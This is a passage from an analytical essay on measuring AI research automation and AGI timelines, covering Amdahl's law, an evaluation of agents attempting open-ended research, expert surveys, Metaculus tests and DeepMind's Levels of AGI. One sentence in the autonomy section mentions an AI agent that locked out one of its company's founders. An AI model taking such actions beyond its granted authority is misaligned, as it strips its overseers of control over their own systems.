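| Decide | 3 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Design | 3 | 2 | 80 | 30 | 53 |
| Build | 8 | 7 | 160 | 100 | 70 |
| Run | 4 | 3 | 480 | 20 | 462 |
| Analyse | 4 | 3 | 120 | 40 | 84 |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 40 | 10 | 31 |
| Total | 25 | 17 | 1,000 | 200 | 820 |

The AI leads 68 per cent of the tasks, but the project is only 22 per cent faster (1,000 ÷ 820 = 1.22). The tasks it leads used to take 200 of the project's 1,000 hours and now take 20. If the AI did them instantly, the project would still take 800 hours and be only 25 per cent faster.

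The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. If work that took a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.2 and *s* is 10. However large *s* is, the whole process cannot become more than 1 / (1 − *p*) times faster, because the remaining work takes as long as before.

In this project, most of the remaining time goes to one task in the "run" phase, waiting 460 hours for a training run to finish. If the AI did the other 24 tasks ten times as quickly, the project would take 514 hours. It would be 1.95 times as fast, just short of doubling, with AI leading 96 per cent of the tasks.

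The laboratory could reasonably claim to have an intern by OpenAI's definition if some of the 100 hours of building consisted of well-defined tasks lasting a few days. On an index that counted tasks, 68 per cent of its work would be at AL4, but only 20 per cent would be if tasks were weighted by their original hours. If its other projects were similar, the laboratory would be nowhere near doubling its pace. Anthropic's results from the autumn of 2026 are therefore consistent with each other. Claude could do large parts of more than 90 per cent of the company's research work, and lead 26 per cent, without coming close to doubling the pace of progress.

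These numbers are invented, but both companies describe bottlenecks of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, and the company called this an example of Amdahl's law. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and thinks computing power may become a more important limit. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the hardware assigned to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed hardware. OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips, as one would expect if chips were scarce.

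Agents can also run for a very long time without speeding up progress proportionately. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If they ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees. If they had achieved as much as 126,000 good researchers, the acceleration would probably have been obvious without Anthropic having to search its records for evidence of it. Earlier in 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd similarly thought, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a great deal.

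However, the calculation assumes that the project is a fixed sequence, when researchers can start a second project while they wait for the first training run. More importantly, it assumes that the AI does the same tasks faster without changing which tasks are necessary, which could also be wrong. If the AI suggested a smaller experiment that answered the question in half the training time, that would save 230 hours, more than the AI saves by leading all 17 tasks. The project would then take 590 hours and be 1.69 times as fast.

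The AI wouldn't have to lead any more tasks to do this. A person might ask it for suggestions and choose one, which would count as AL2 or AL3 on Epoch AI's scale. So the measures could also diverge in the opposite direction, with a low score on the index and a much faster pace. High-level planning makes up very little of what OpenAI's agents produce, but a small improvement in it could matter more than a large increase in the amount of code they write.

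### An outside check on open-ended research

OpenAI and Anthropic both graded their own progress. Public benchmarks are an alternative, but many test a narrow part of research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark 15 months later. In these tasks, somebody else has already chosen the question and found a method that works. Epoch AI makes a similar criticism of the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons.

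*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded what the agent wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation". The agent could not find the answers online or remember them from training, and the graders had spent months on the same problems.

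One paper was about how to describe and control the personas of language models. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data that differs from the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. They could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Yet the agents had done all of the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed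 beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. Their problems began when an early experiment failed. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, often using small or artificial datasets. It then spent most of its remaining time on a paper about why nothing worked. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

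Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's Codex software, to check whether the first set-up had caused the problems. The new agent found a more realistic dataset, but most of the other problems happened again. It also managed its budget badly, this time by spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

This evidence is useful, but it comes from only two papers. The graders knew they were reading an AI's work and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had only six days, much less time than the original authors, although more time would probably not have helped, since the agents left so much of their budget unspent. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, were on the core team, and the team discloses in its paper that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement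 is imminent. To let others check its interpretation, the team released the reviews and, for the one original paper that had since become public, the agent's detailed logs.

The result is compatible with OpenAI's claim to have an intern. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents an open-ended question and no direction on how to answer it, while OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks with a person in charge. The result also supports part of the claim, because the agents did several days of skilled engineering with very little help. The forecasting group AI Futures likewise treats an automated coder as an earlier stage than an automated researcher. The failures matter more for the 2028 goal, at least if it means something like Pachocki's laboratory, which would have to detect on its own that a line of research was unproductive.

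Nobody knows how much open-ended research even that goal requires. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that an AI company might make rapid progress mostly by improving scores on well-specified problems, where agents have sometimes beaten human experts. An agent that cut the cost of training by 5 per cent every month would almost halve it in a year (0.95^12 = 0.54), even if it produced no research that a conference would accept.

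Newer models may also do better. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went far beyond the engineering in these experiments. But Alpöge had chosen the approach, and a computer could check the result, so the proof is not strong evidence about whether a system can recognise a bad research plan and replace it.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model in the first round because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and they were still trying to get access. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could run shadow evaluations on unrestricted models and check the grades in the R&D Automation Index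 against the records behind them.

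## How surveys and forecasting questions word the endpoint

Small differences in wording can move a forecast of advanced AI by decades. In October 2023, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave even odds by 2116.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They surveyed people who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15 per cent according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts has run the survey with nearly the same questions since 2016, so the results show how opinion has changed as well as how much wording matters.

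### Every task or every occupation

In the survey, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better ...". Full automation of labour is achieved when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the job unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. For both endpoints, Grace and colleagues told participants to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. This exclusion also covers serving diners who insist on a human waiter.

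These wordings require machines to do everything without help and at a lower cost than human workers, but they don't require anyone to be using the machines. They are less clear about which workers the machines must outperform, since a machine could be better than the average surgeon but worse than the best one.

The label HLMI used to refer to an easier milestone. In their 2012 and 2013 survey of 170 people working in AI, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their dates and AI Impacts' dates are therefore for different events. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes their survey and notes that only 29 of the 170 were among the most-cited authors in the field.

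The way researchers combine the answers also affects the date. Each participant in the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent, which was 2047. People usually call this the survey's median, but it is not the date that the middle researcher gave. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. In an extreme case, if 51 researchers out of 100 were certain of 2035 and the other 49 were certain of 2150, the average would reach 50 per cent in 2035. If two of the 51 switched to 2150, the average would not reach 50 per cent until 2150.

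The format of the question also affects forecasts, even when the endpoint is the same. Half of the participants gave a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three years. For HLMI, answers in the first format put a 50% chance 17 years away, and answers in the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

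### Why the gap is puzzling

The forecasts put full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though HLMI seems to imply full automation. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in any job, such as a surgeon's, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

The gap also appeared before 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports the first survey, in which 352 researchers gave full automation an even chance within 122 years. The gap was more than sixty years in each of the first three rounds. Grace and colleagues call it surprising and don't know what causes it.

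The gap in years makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The chance of HLMI rises from 10 per cent in 2027 to 50 per cent in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. The chance of full automation rises from 10 per cent in 2037 to 50 per cent in 2116, or about half a point a year. If everyone became ten percentage points less confident, the 50 per cent date would therefore move about five years later for HLMI and about twenty years later for full automation. Comparing the probabilities for a single year is fairer. By 2047, HLMI has a 50 per cent chance and full automation has roughly 15 to 20 per cent, if its curve rises fairly smoothly between the two known points. That is still a very large difference for two endpoints that ought to be nearly the same.

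One possible cause is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who answered the full automation question may have allowed for wars or bans. But for this alone to lower the probability from 50 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent, they would have had to see a 60 to 70 per cent chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent full automation by 2047, which seems too pessimistic for the average AI researcher.

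The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for full automation, participants considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon at work brings to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. AI Impacts could easily test this by leaving out the earlier questions for half the participants.

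The first of two further suggestions in the paper's preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is that people think of physical work when they hear about occupations but not when they hear about tasks. The jobs that participants named as the last to be automated are evidence against this. Computer and mathematical work got the most answers (91), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sport and media (39). Plumbers and roofers would have been more obvious choices for someone thinking of physical work. But the participants were mostly computer scientists, who may have been especially aware of what makes their own jobs difficult.

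The other suggestion is that people took "fully automatable" to mean that machines had actually replaced the workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. This is quite plausible, because experts who could consult the survey's text have made the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe its full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording rules out a deployment requirement.

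Participants may also have understood a task as something short and self-contained. A job would then involve more than its tasks, because somebody also has to notice what needs doing, combine the results and deal with whatever goes wrong. The gap between results on GDPval and on the Remote Labor Index, which grades whole projects, shows how much this can matter. If so, the 2047 date is for an easier endpoint than "every task" describes. This reading, the question order and the confusion with adoption could all have contributed, and together they seem a better explanation than disruption or physical work.

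Participants also estimated how much of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area of AI had made since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues projected those rates forward and found that the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. It gives the earlier date some support, though performing at human level in one area of AI is much easier than doing every task.

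### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of a fourth survey round. The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers had answered the survey in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from a Hungarian business news site, gives the survey's dates and describes the sample. The earlier dates below are from Grace and colleagues.

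| Survey conducted | Researchers | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has narrowed since 2022 but is still more than half a century. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey are still unsure what causes it and think differences in definition and phrasing may be part of the reason.

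AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, then removed people it had invited by mistake. It warns that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences where it finds people to invite. If people at those companies expect faster progress than academics do, a more representative sample would have produced an earlier date.

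The delay in publication is a bigger problem. The researchers answered before any of the six AI systems in the first round of the Remote Labor Index existed, so 2042 reflects what they thought at the end of 2024.

Respondents give much earlier dates when the definition sets a much lower bar. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. This definition doesn't require the system to do every task, cost less than a person or work unaided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought such a system already existed and another 43.7 per cent expected it within five years. The survey was small and took place nearly two years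 after AI Impacts' survey, so the wording accounts for only part of the difference.

### A panel that would vote on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more detailed definition than any of these, and a different way of deciding whether AI has met it. It runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who are people with very good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what they predicted in April and May 2026. AGI was to be a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

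- **Performance.** In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- **Cost.** Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This definition settles most of the parameters that OpenAI's charter leaves open. The share is 90 per cent, the comparison class is specific, and the 2025 baseline keeps the standard from rising as professionals start to use better tools. But the definition doesn't limit how much help the system may have from people, and "can outperform" leaves open how often the system must succeed.

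The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. It did not ask when the system would exist. The median expert gave a probability of 80 per cent and a year of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

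Reports of this forecast can easily omit the condition. A single forecaster who held the experts' median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40 per cent, which is half of 80 per cent. The overall chance would reach 50 per cent only in about 2057, when the conditional chance reached 62.5 per cent. Most people would quote 2050, which is therefore about seven years earlier than the date they probably have in mind.

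A footnote in the institute's own article could also mislead readers. It describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition compares the system with the best person instead of someone at the 90th percentile, drops the requirement to succeed in every occupation, and doesn't mention cost. A reader who used it would attach the 2050 date to a different endpoint.

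In most respects, HLMI is the more demanding of the two. It includes physical work, covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The institute's definition sets a stricter standard of human performance and requires the system to be on sale. The panel's date is later than the one AI Impacts' researchers gave, even with the condition attached and after another 16 months of progress. The wording of the definitions can't easily explain this, since the less demanding one would be expected to have the earlier date. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who build AI systems, and a majority vote could come years after the system itself.

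If the answer depends on a vote, panelists also have to predict opinions as well as technology. In an earlier question, the institute initially presented a result as a 23 per cent probability that AI in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. After criticism, it reworded the result to state that the average expert thought 23 per cent of panelists would choose that scenario, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel. Experts who expect very different futures could give that same answer. One might see a 23 per cent chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid, while another might be certain of moderate progress that 23 per cent of the panel would call rapid.

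The AGI question avoids this confusion because the institute asked for the chance that a majority would agree. The first expert would answer 23 per cent and the second close to zero. But both would still be predicting the views of a panel that will have mostly different members in 2050. Those members may apply the written definition strictly or vote on whether AI seems impressive.

### The two Metaculus questions

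The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI by a list of tests. Users give a range of dates, and the site combines them into a community forecast. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) has the easier tests of its two main questions on the subject. They are "all easily completable by a typical college-educated human", according to the part of the question reproduced in Our World in Data (2023). The harder question, about the "first general AI system", sets tests that at least some humans can complete, according to a copy on a prediction market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

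Each question has four tests, and a system has to pass all four. The verdicts below are for systems available in late 2026.

| Question | Test | Do current systems pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for chatbots | Probably, but the contest no longer runs |
| Weakly general | At least 90% on WinoGrande, or a similar set of common-sense puzzles about what a word refers to | Very probably |
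| Weakly general | A 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | The score, yes; the limit on training data, probably not |
| Weakly general | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and exploring all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | No widely accepted demonstration |
| First general | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine | No widely accepted demonstration |
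| First general | Assembling a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from instructions written for people | No widely accepted demonstration |
| First general | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | The average, yes; every subject, doubtful |
| First general | At least 90% at the first attempt on interview-level problems from APPS, a set of programming tasks | Probably, but developers rarely report it now |

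Both questions also require one unified system. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe a game while playing it. A chatbot that handed the game to a separate Atari program would not count. This requirement is stricter than the wording of OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural.

The doubtful entries have little to do with intelligence. Developers train language models on so much internet text that it almost certainly includes more than ten SAT papers, so a model could get every answer right and still break the rule limiting how many it can train on. Some of MMLU's official answers are wrong, and researchers who checked them found especially many errors in virology. If more than a quarter of the answers in a subject are wrong, a system that knows the subject perfectly will score below 75 per cent.

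### Why the easier question moved later

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems improved rapidly on most benchmarks, but the median forecast date for the weakly general system moved later. The first three rows below come from saved copies of the Metaculus question, and the last comes from Metaculus's list of AGI questions.

| Date of forecast | Median date for a weakly general system | Time still to go |
|---|---|---|
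| 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 21 months |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |

The Metaculus median for a weakly general AI system had been even earlier, at 18 October 2025, when a Manifold user opened a market on the same subject, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*. Since then, the median has stayed about two years ahead of the current date.

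Much of the movement is to be expected when a predicted event fails to happen. In August 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25 per cent chance that the system would arrive by 9 January 2026 and a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by 19 April 2027, which implies a chance of between 35 and 40 per cent by late July 2026. No qualifying system had arrived by then. If forecasters had spread that 35 to 40 per cent over the remaining dates in proportion to their existing forecast, the median would have moved to about the middle of 2029.

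The actual median in July 2026 was nearly a year earlier than that. So the forecasters had, if anything, become more optimistic about the time remaining, possibly because of rising benchmark scores. The calculation is rough because it estimates the shape of the forecast from three points. Some of the roughly 1,800 forecasters may also not have updated their answers, which would have kept the median too early.

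A question with four tests resolves only when a system passes the hardest one, which helps explain why the system hadn't arrived even though AI had improved so much. Suppose systems are certain to pass three of the tests by 2027 and have an even chance of passing the fourth by August 2028. The median is then August 2028, and better results on the first three tests cannot bring it forward. Most of the recent progress was in mathematics, programming and office work, where systems could already pass the relevant tests. One trader in the Manifold market bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

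Even if a model could already explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game, the Metaculus question would stay open until someone demonstrated it. The 2028 date is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will run the tests. AI companies compete on programming and professional work, and have little to gain from spending weeks on an Atari game under Metaculus's exact conditions.

Over a longer period, the forecasts have moved in the opposite direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast dates for both Metaculus questions went from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. In July 2026, the median forecast for the first general system was October 2032, even though the question includes a robotics test unlike anything in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. The question's four tests, however difficult, cover far less than the institute's definition, which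 includes every non-physical occupation.

### Settling the question and measuring the right thing

The Metaculus tests have the advantage that people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether a system has explored 24 rooms. The definition of HLMI includes no comparable test. If a company announced that its machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, AI Impacts would have no agreed way to check the claim or to tell which participants' forecasts were right.

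The disadvantage is that the tests were only signs of general ability, though they were fairly good ones when the question opened in January 2020. The programs that played Atari games couldn't hold a conversation, and it seemed reasonable that a single system able to do both, and SAT mathematics as well, could do a great deal else. Metaculus ran the easier question under a more ambitious title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, without the word "weakly". Developers then found that training on huge quantities of text produced systems that were excellent at exams and conversation but couldn't be trusted with a week's work, so passing the tests became much weaker evidence of general ability.

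The criteria can now be wrong in either direction. A system might pass all the tests and still fall short of what people wanted to know about. Traders on Manifold's small play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* put the chance of this at 76 per cent even for the harder question. The market's creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still qualify. The figure is very weak evidence, because only a handful of people had traded and the creator's own opinion settles the market, but the worry is reasonable. A system could also do most office jobs well and leave the easier question unresolved because it had not met the video game requirement.

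Relying on expert judgement avoids both errors but brings back the disagreement that the tests were meant to remove. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 depended on whether industry experts agreed that it had arrived. One user refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased, and wanted the creator to write down a definition instead. The Forecasting Research Institute uses both written conditions and a panel vote, and its panel is less exposed to the charge of bias because many members don't work for AI companies. But voting on every non-physical occupation requires evidence about hundreds of jobs, and no benchmark comes close to providing it.

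Metaculus could make its questions more informative, while keeping tests that anyone can check, by asking for a separate date for each test as well as one for all four together. Readers could then see whether a move from 2027 to 2028 reflected new doubts about AI or only that no system had yet scored well enough on a 1980s video game.

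## Levels of AGI and the attempts to measure them

Metaculus leaves each of its questions open until one system passes all four tests, so passing three has the same effect as passing none. A level scheme records partial progress. The best-known is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2023 and revised in September 2025. It grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, and has a separate scale for how much autonomy people give them. It doesn't include a test, but two later projects have tried to develop one based on theories of human cognition.

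### Six principles for defining AGI

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier definitions and tests, and drew six principles from their strengths and weaknesses:

1. A definition should focus on capabilities, not processes. A system doesn't have to think as people do, or be conscious.
2. It should cover both generality and performance. A program that attempts everything but often gets it wrong does not perform well enough.
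3. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
4. It should focus on potential, not deployment.
5. Tests should have ecological validity, meaning that they use tasks people value in real life, even if these are harder to mark.
6. It should describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint.

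A definition based on potential includes any system that has shown it can do the tasks, even if the law prevents its use. Morris and colleagues also want to test dangerous abilities, which this definition lets them do in a sealed environment.

Potential can be hard to establish. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, though by their own rule they should compare it only with people who have learned to draw. They think it may be only "Competent" in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that get the best results, and they conclude that tests should resemble real use. But such tests would grade an ordinary user's results rather than the skilled user's results that show a system's potential, and they don't say which should take priority.

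Because the scheme describes a path, it can include definitions that would otherwise compete. Morris and colleagues place several of them on their scale.

| Earlier account of AGI or something close to it | Level |
|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig: the language models of 2023 are already AGI, because they are so general | Emerging |
| Shane Legg: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do | Competent |
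| Murray Shanahan: AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human | Competent |
| Mustafa Suleyman: AI that can do complex tasks in the open world, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million within months | Competent |
| OpenAI's charter: systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Exceptional |

The scale is useful because people who disagree about whether a chatbot is AGI may agree entirely about what it can do, and they can use the scale to say so. But some of its placings are doubtful. For example, it places a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months at "Competent", which requires matching the median skilled adult, though very few skilled investors could do that.

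Morris and colleagues place the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter at "Exceptional", the 99th percentile of skilled adults. This fits if "outperform humans" means outperforming nearly all of them, but the charter doesn't specify that. If it means outperforming the typical worker, a system just above the "Competent" threshold would qualify. Morris and colleagues also expect job losses to become a serious risk at "Expert", one level below "Exceptional", as more industries reach the point where machines can replace workers. That is hard to reconcile with placing what they call OpenAI's "threshold of labor replacement" at "Exceptional".

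### Performance, generality and autonomy

The main scale has six levels, each with a narrow and a general version. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
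| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based language program | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

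The examples date from September 2023. In their 2025 revision, Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the old gradings. The empty cells therefore do not show how models from 2025 or 2026 would be graded.

The steps between the levels are very uneven. Among a million skilled programmers, a system at the 99th percentile would still be worse than about 10,000 of them, and it would have to overtake them all to reach the next level. There is also a gap between Levels 0 and 1, because a chatbot that did worse than an unskilled adult at most tasks wouldn't fit Level 0, since it is AI, and wouldn't reach Level 1.

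A general system's level is the minimum it achieves on most tasks, so it may do much better on some. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots were "Competent" at short essays and simple programming, but only "Emerging" at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They suggested that developers publish each model's levels on different tasks along with the model.

Autonomy has its own scale, which describes how people and an AI system divide the work.

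| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates the dull parts | Using a search engine |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does something substantial, but only when asked | Having a model summarise documents |
| 3. Collaborator | The two work as equals | Training against a chess program |
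| 4. Expert | The AI drives the work, with human guidance | Using AI to advance scientific discovery |
| 5. Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that needs no supervision |

The labels can be confusing because "Expert" is Level 3 for performance and Level 4 for autonomy, but separating the two scales is useful. In "Levels of AGI", greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use. A driving examiner may want a learner to drive a car with no automation, even when fully self-driving cars are common. People can also grant autonomy too early, as the company whose AI agent locked out one of its founders seems to have done. The grades in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index similarly record who does the work, so a high grade doesn't establish how well the system does it.

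### How the share of tasks decides the level

The word "most" is as imprecise here as it is in OpenAI's charter. Morris and colleagues define a level by performance on "most" cognitive tasks, and elsewhere refer to passing "the majority" of a future benchmark. But they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably less than 100. They mention 90 per cent only as an example and leave the number to later research.

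In a hypothetical example, examiners test a system on ten tasks and compare its performance on each task with that of adults who have the relevant skill.

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults | Level on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Solving equations | 99.5 | Exceptional |
| Writing short programs | 99 | Exceptional |
| Translating a contract | 96 | Expert |
| Summarising a long report | 95 | Expert |
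| Answering medical questions | 93 | Expert |
| Drafting a letter of complaint | 91 | Expert |
| Reading charts | 72 | Competent |
| Planning a conference | 58 | Competent |
| Learning a new board game from its rules | 35 | Emerging |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 20 | Emerging |

If "most" means 60 per cent, the system is "Expert" (Level 3), because it reaches at least that level on six of the ten tasks. At 70 or 80 per cent it is "Competent" (Level 2), because it reaches at least that level on eight. At 90 per cent it needs nine tasks, so it falls to "Emerging" (Level 1). In general, if there are *n* tasks and the required share is *s*, the tasks are ranked from best to worst and the system's level is its level on task number *sn*, with *sn* rounded up. A 90 per cent rule therefore grades this system on its ninth-best task.

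The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the examiners replaced the board game with proofreading, and the system scored at the 95th percentile on it, the system would be "Competent" even under the 90 per cent rule. Morris and colleagues also ask whether some tasks, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. The last two tasks in the table are metacognitive, so making them compulsory would keep the system at "Emerging" whatever share of tasks the rule required.

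Morris and colleagues think nobody can list every task that a general intelligence could do, so they want a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding new tasks. Testers would look for things that people can typically do and the system can't. Once they could find only very specialised or unusual failures, they could treat the system as general for practical purposes. This is sensible, but the result depends on how hard the testers look. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the people in the comparison may use AI tools. They lean towards allowing them where that is realistic, as when comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety equipment.

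Morris says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that people appreciate the scheme as a "very practical, empirical definition". It is practical as a vocabulary, but the same article points out that it doesn't specify the tasks, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to establish human skill levels for comparison. Until someone specifies these, two careful examiners could give the same system different levels without either making a mistake.

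### Five grades of generality

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object that the scheme has only two categories for generality. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which could be wider or narrower, but call every system either narrow or general. A program that drives a car and one that plays a single board game both count as narrow, although driving combines many different tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want finer distinctions because forecasts of a system's impact depend on how general it is. They propose five grades of generality, plus a zero for systems that can't do anything in any domain, and apply them to four real systems.

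| Grade | Range of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None given |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None given |

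They also grade autonomy from 0 to 5, and the results support treating it separately. The Waymo car gets a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, while ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. A single scale running from simple tools to independent general systems would not fit either of them well.

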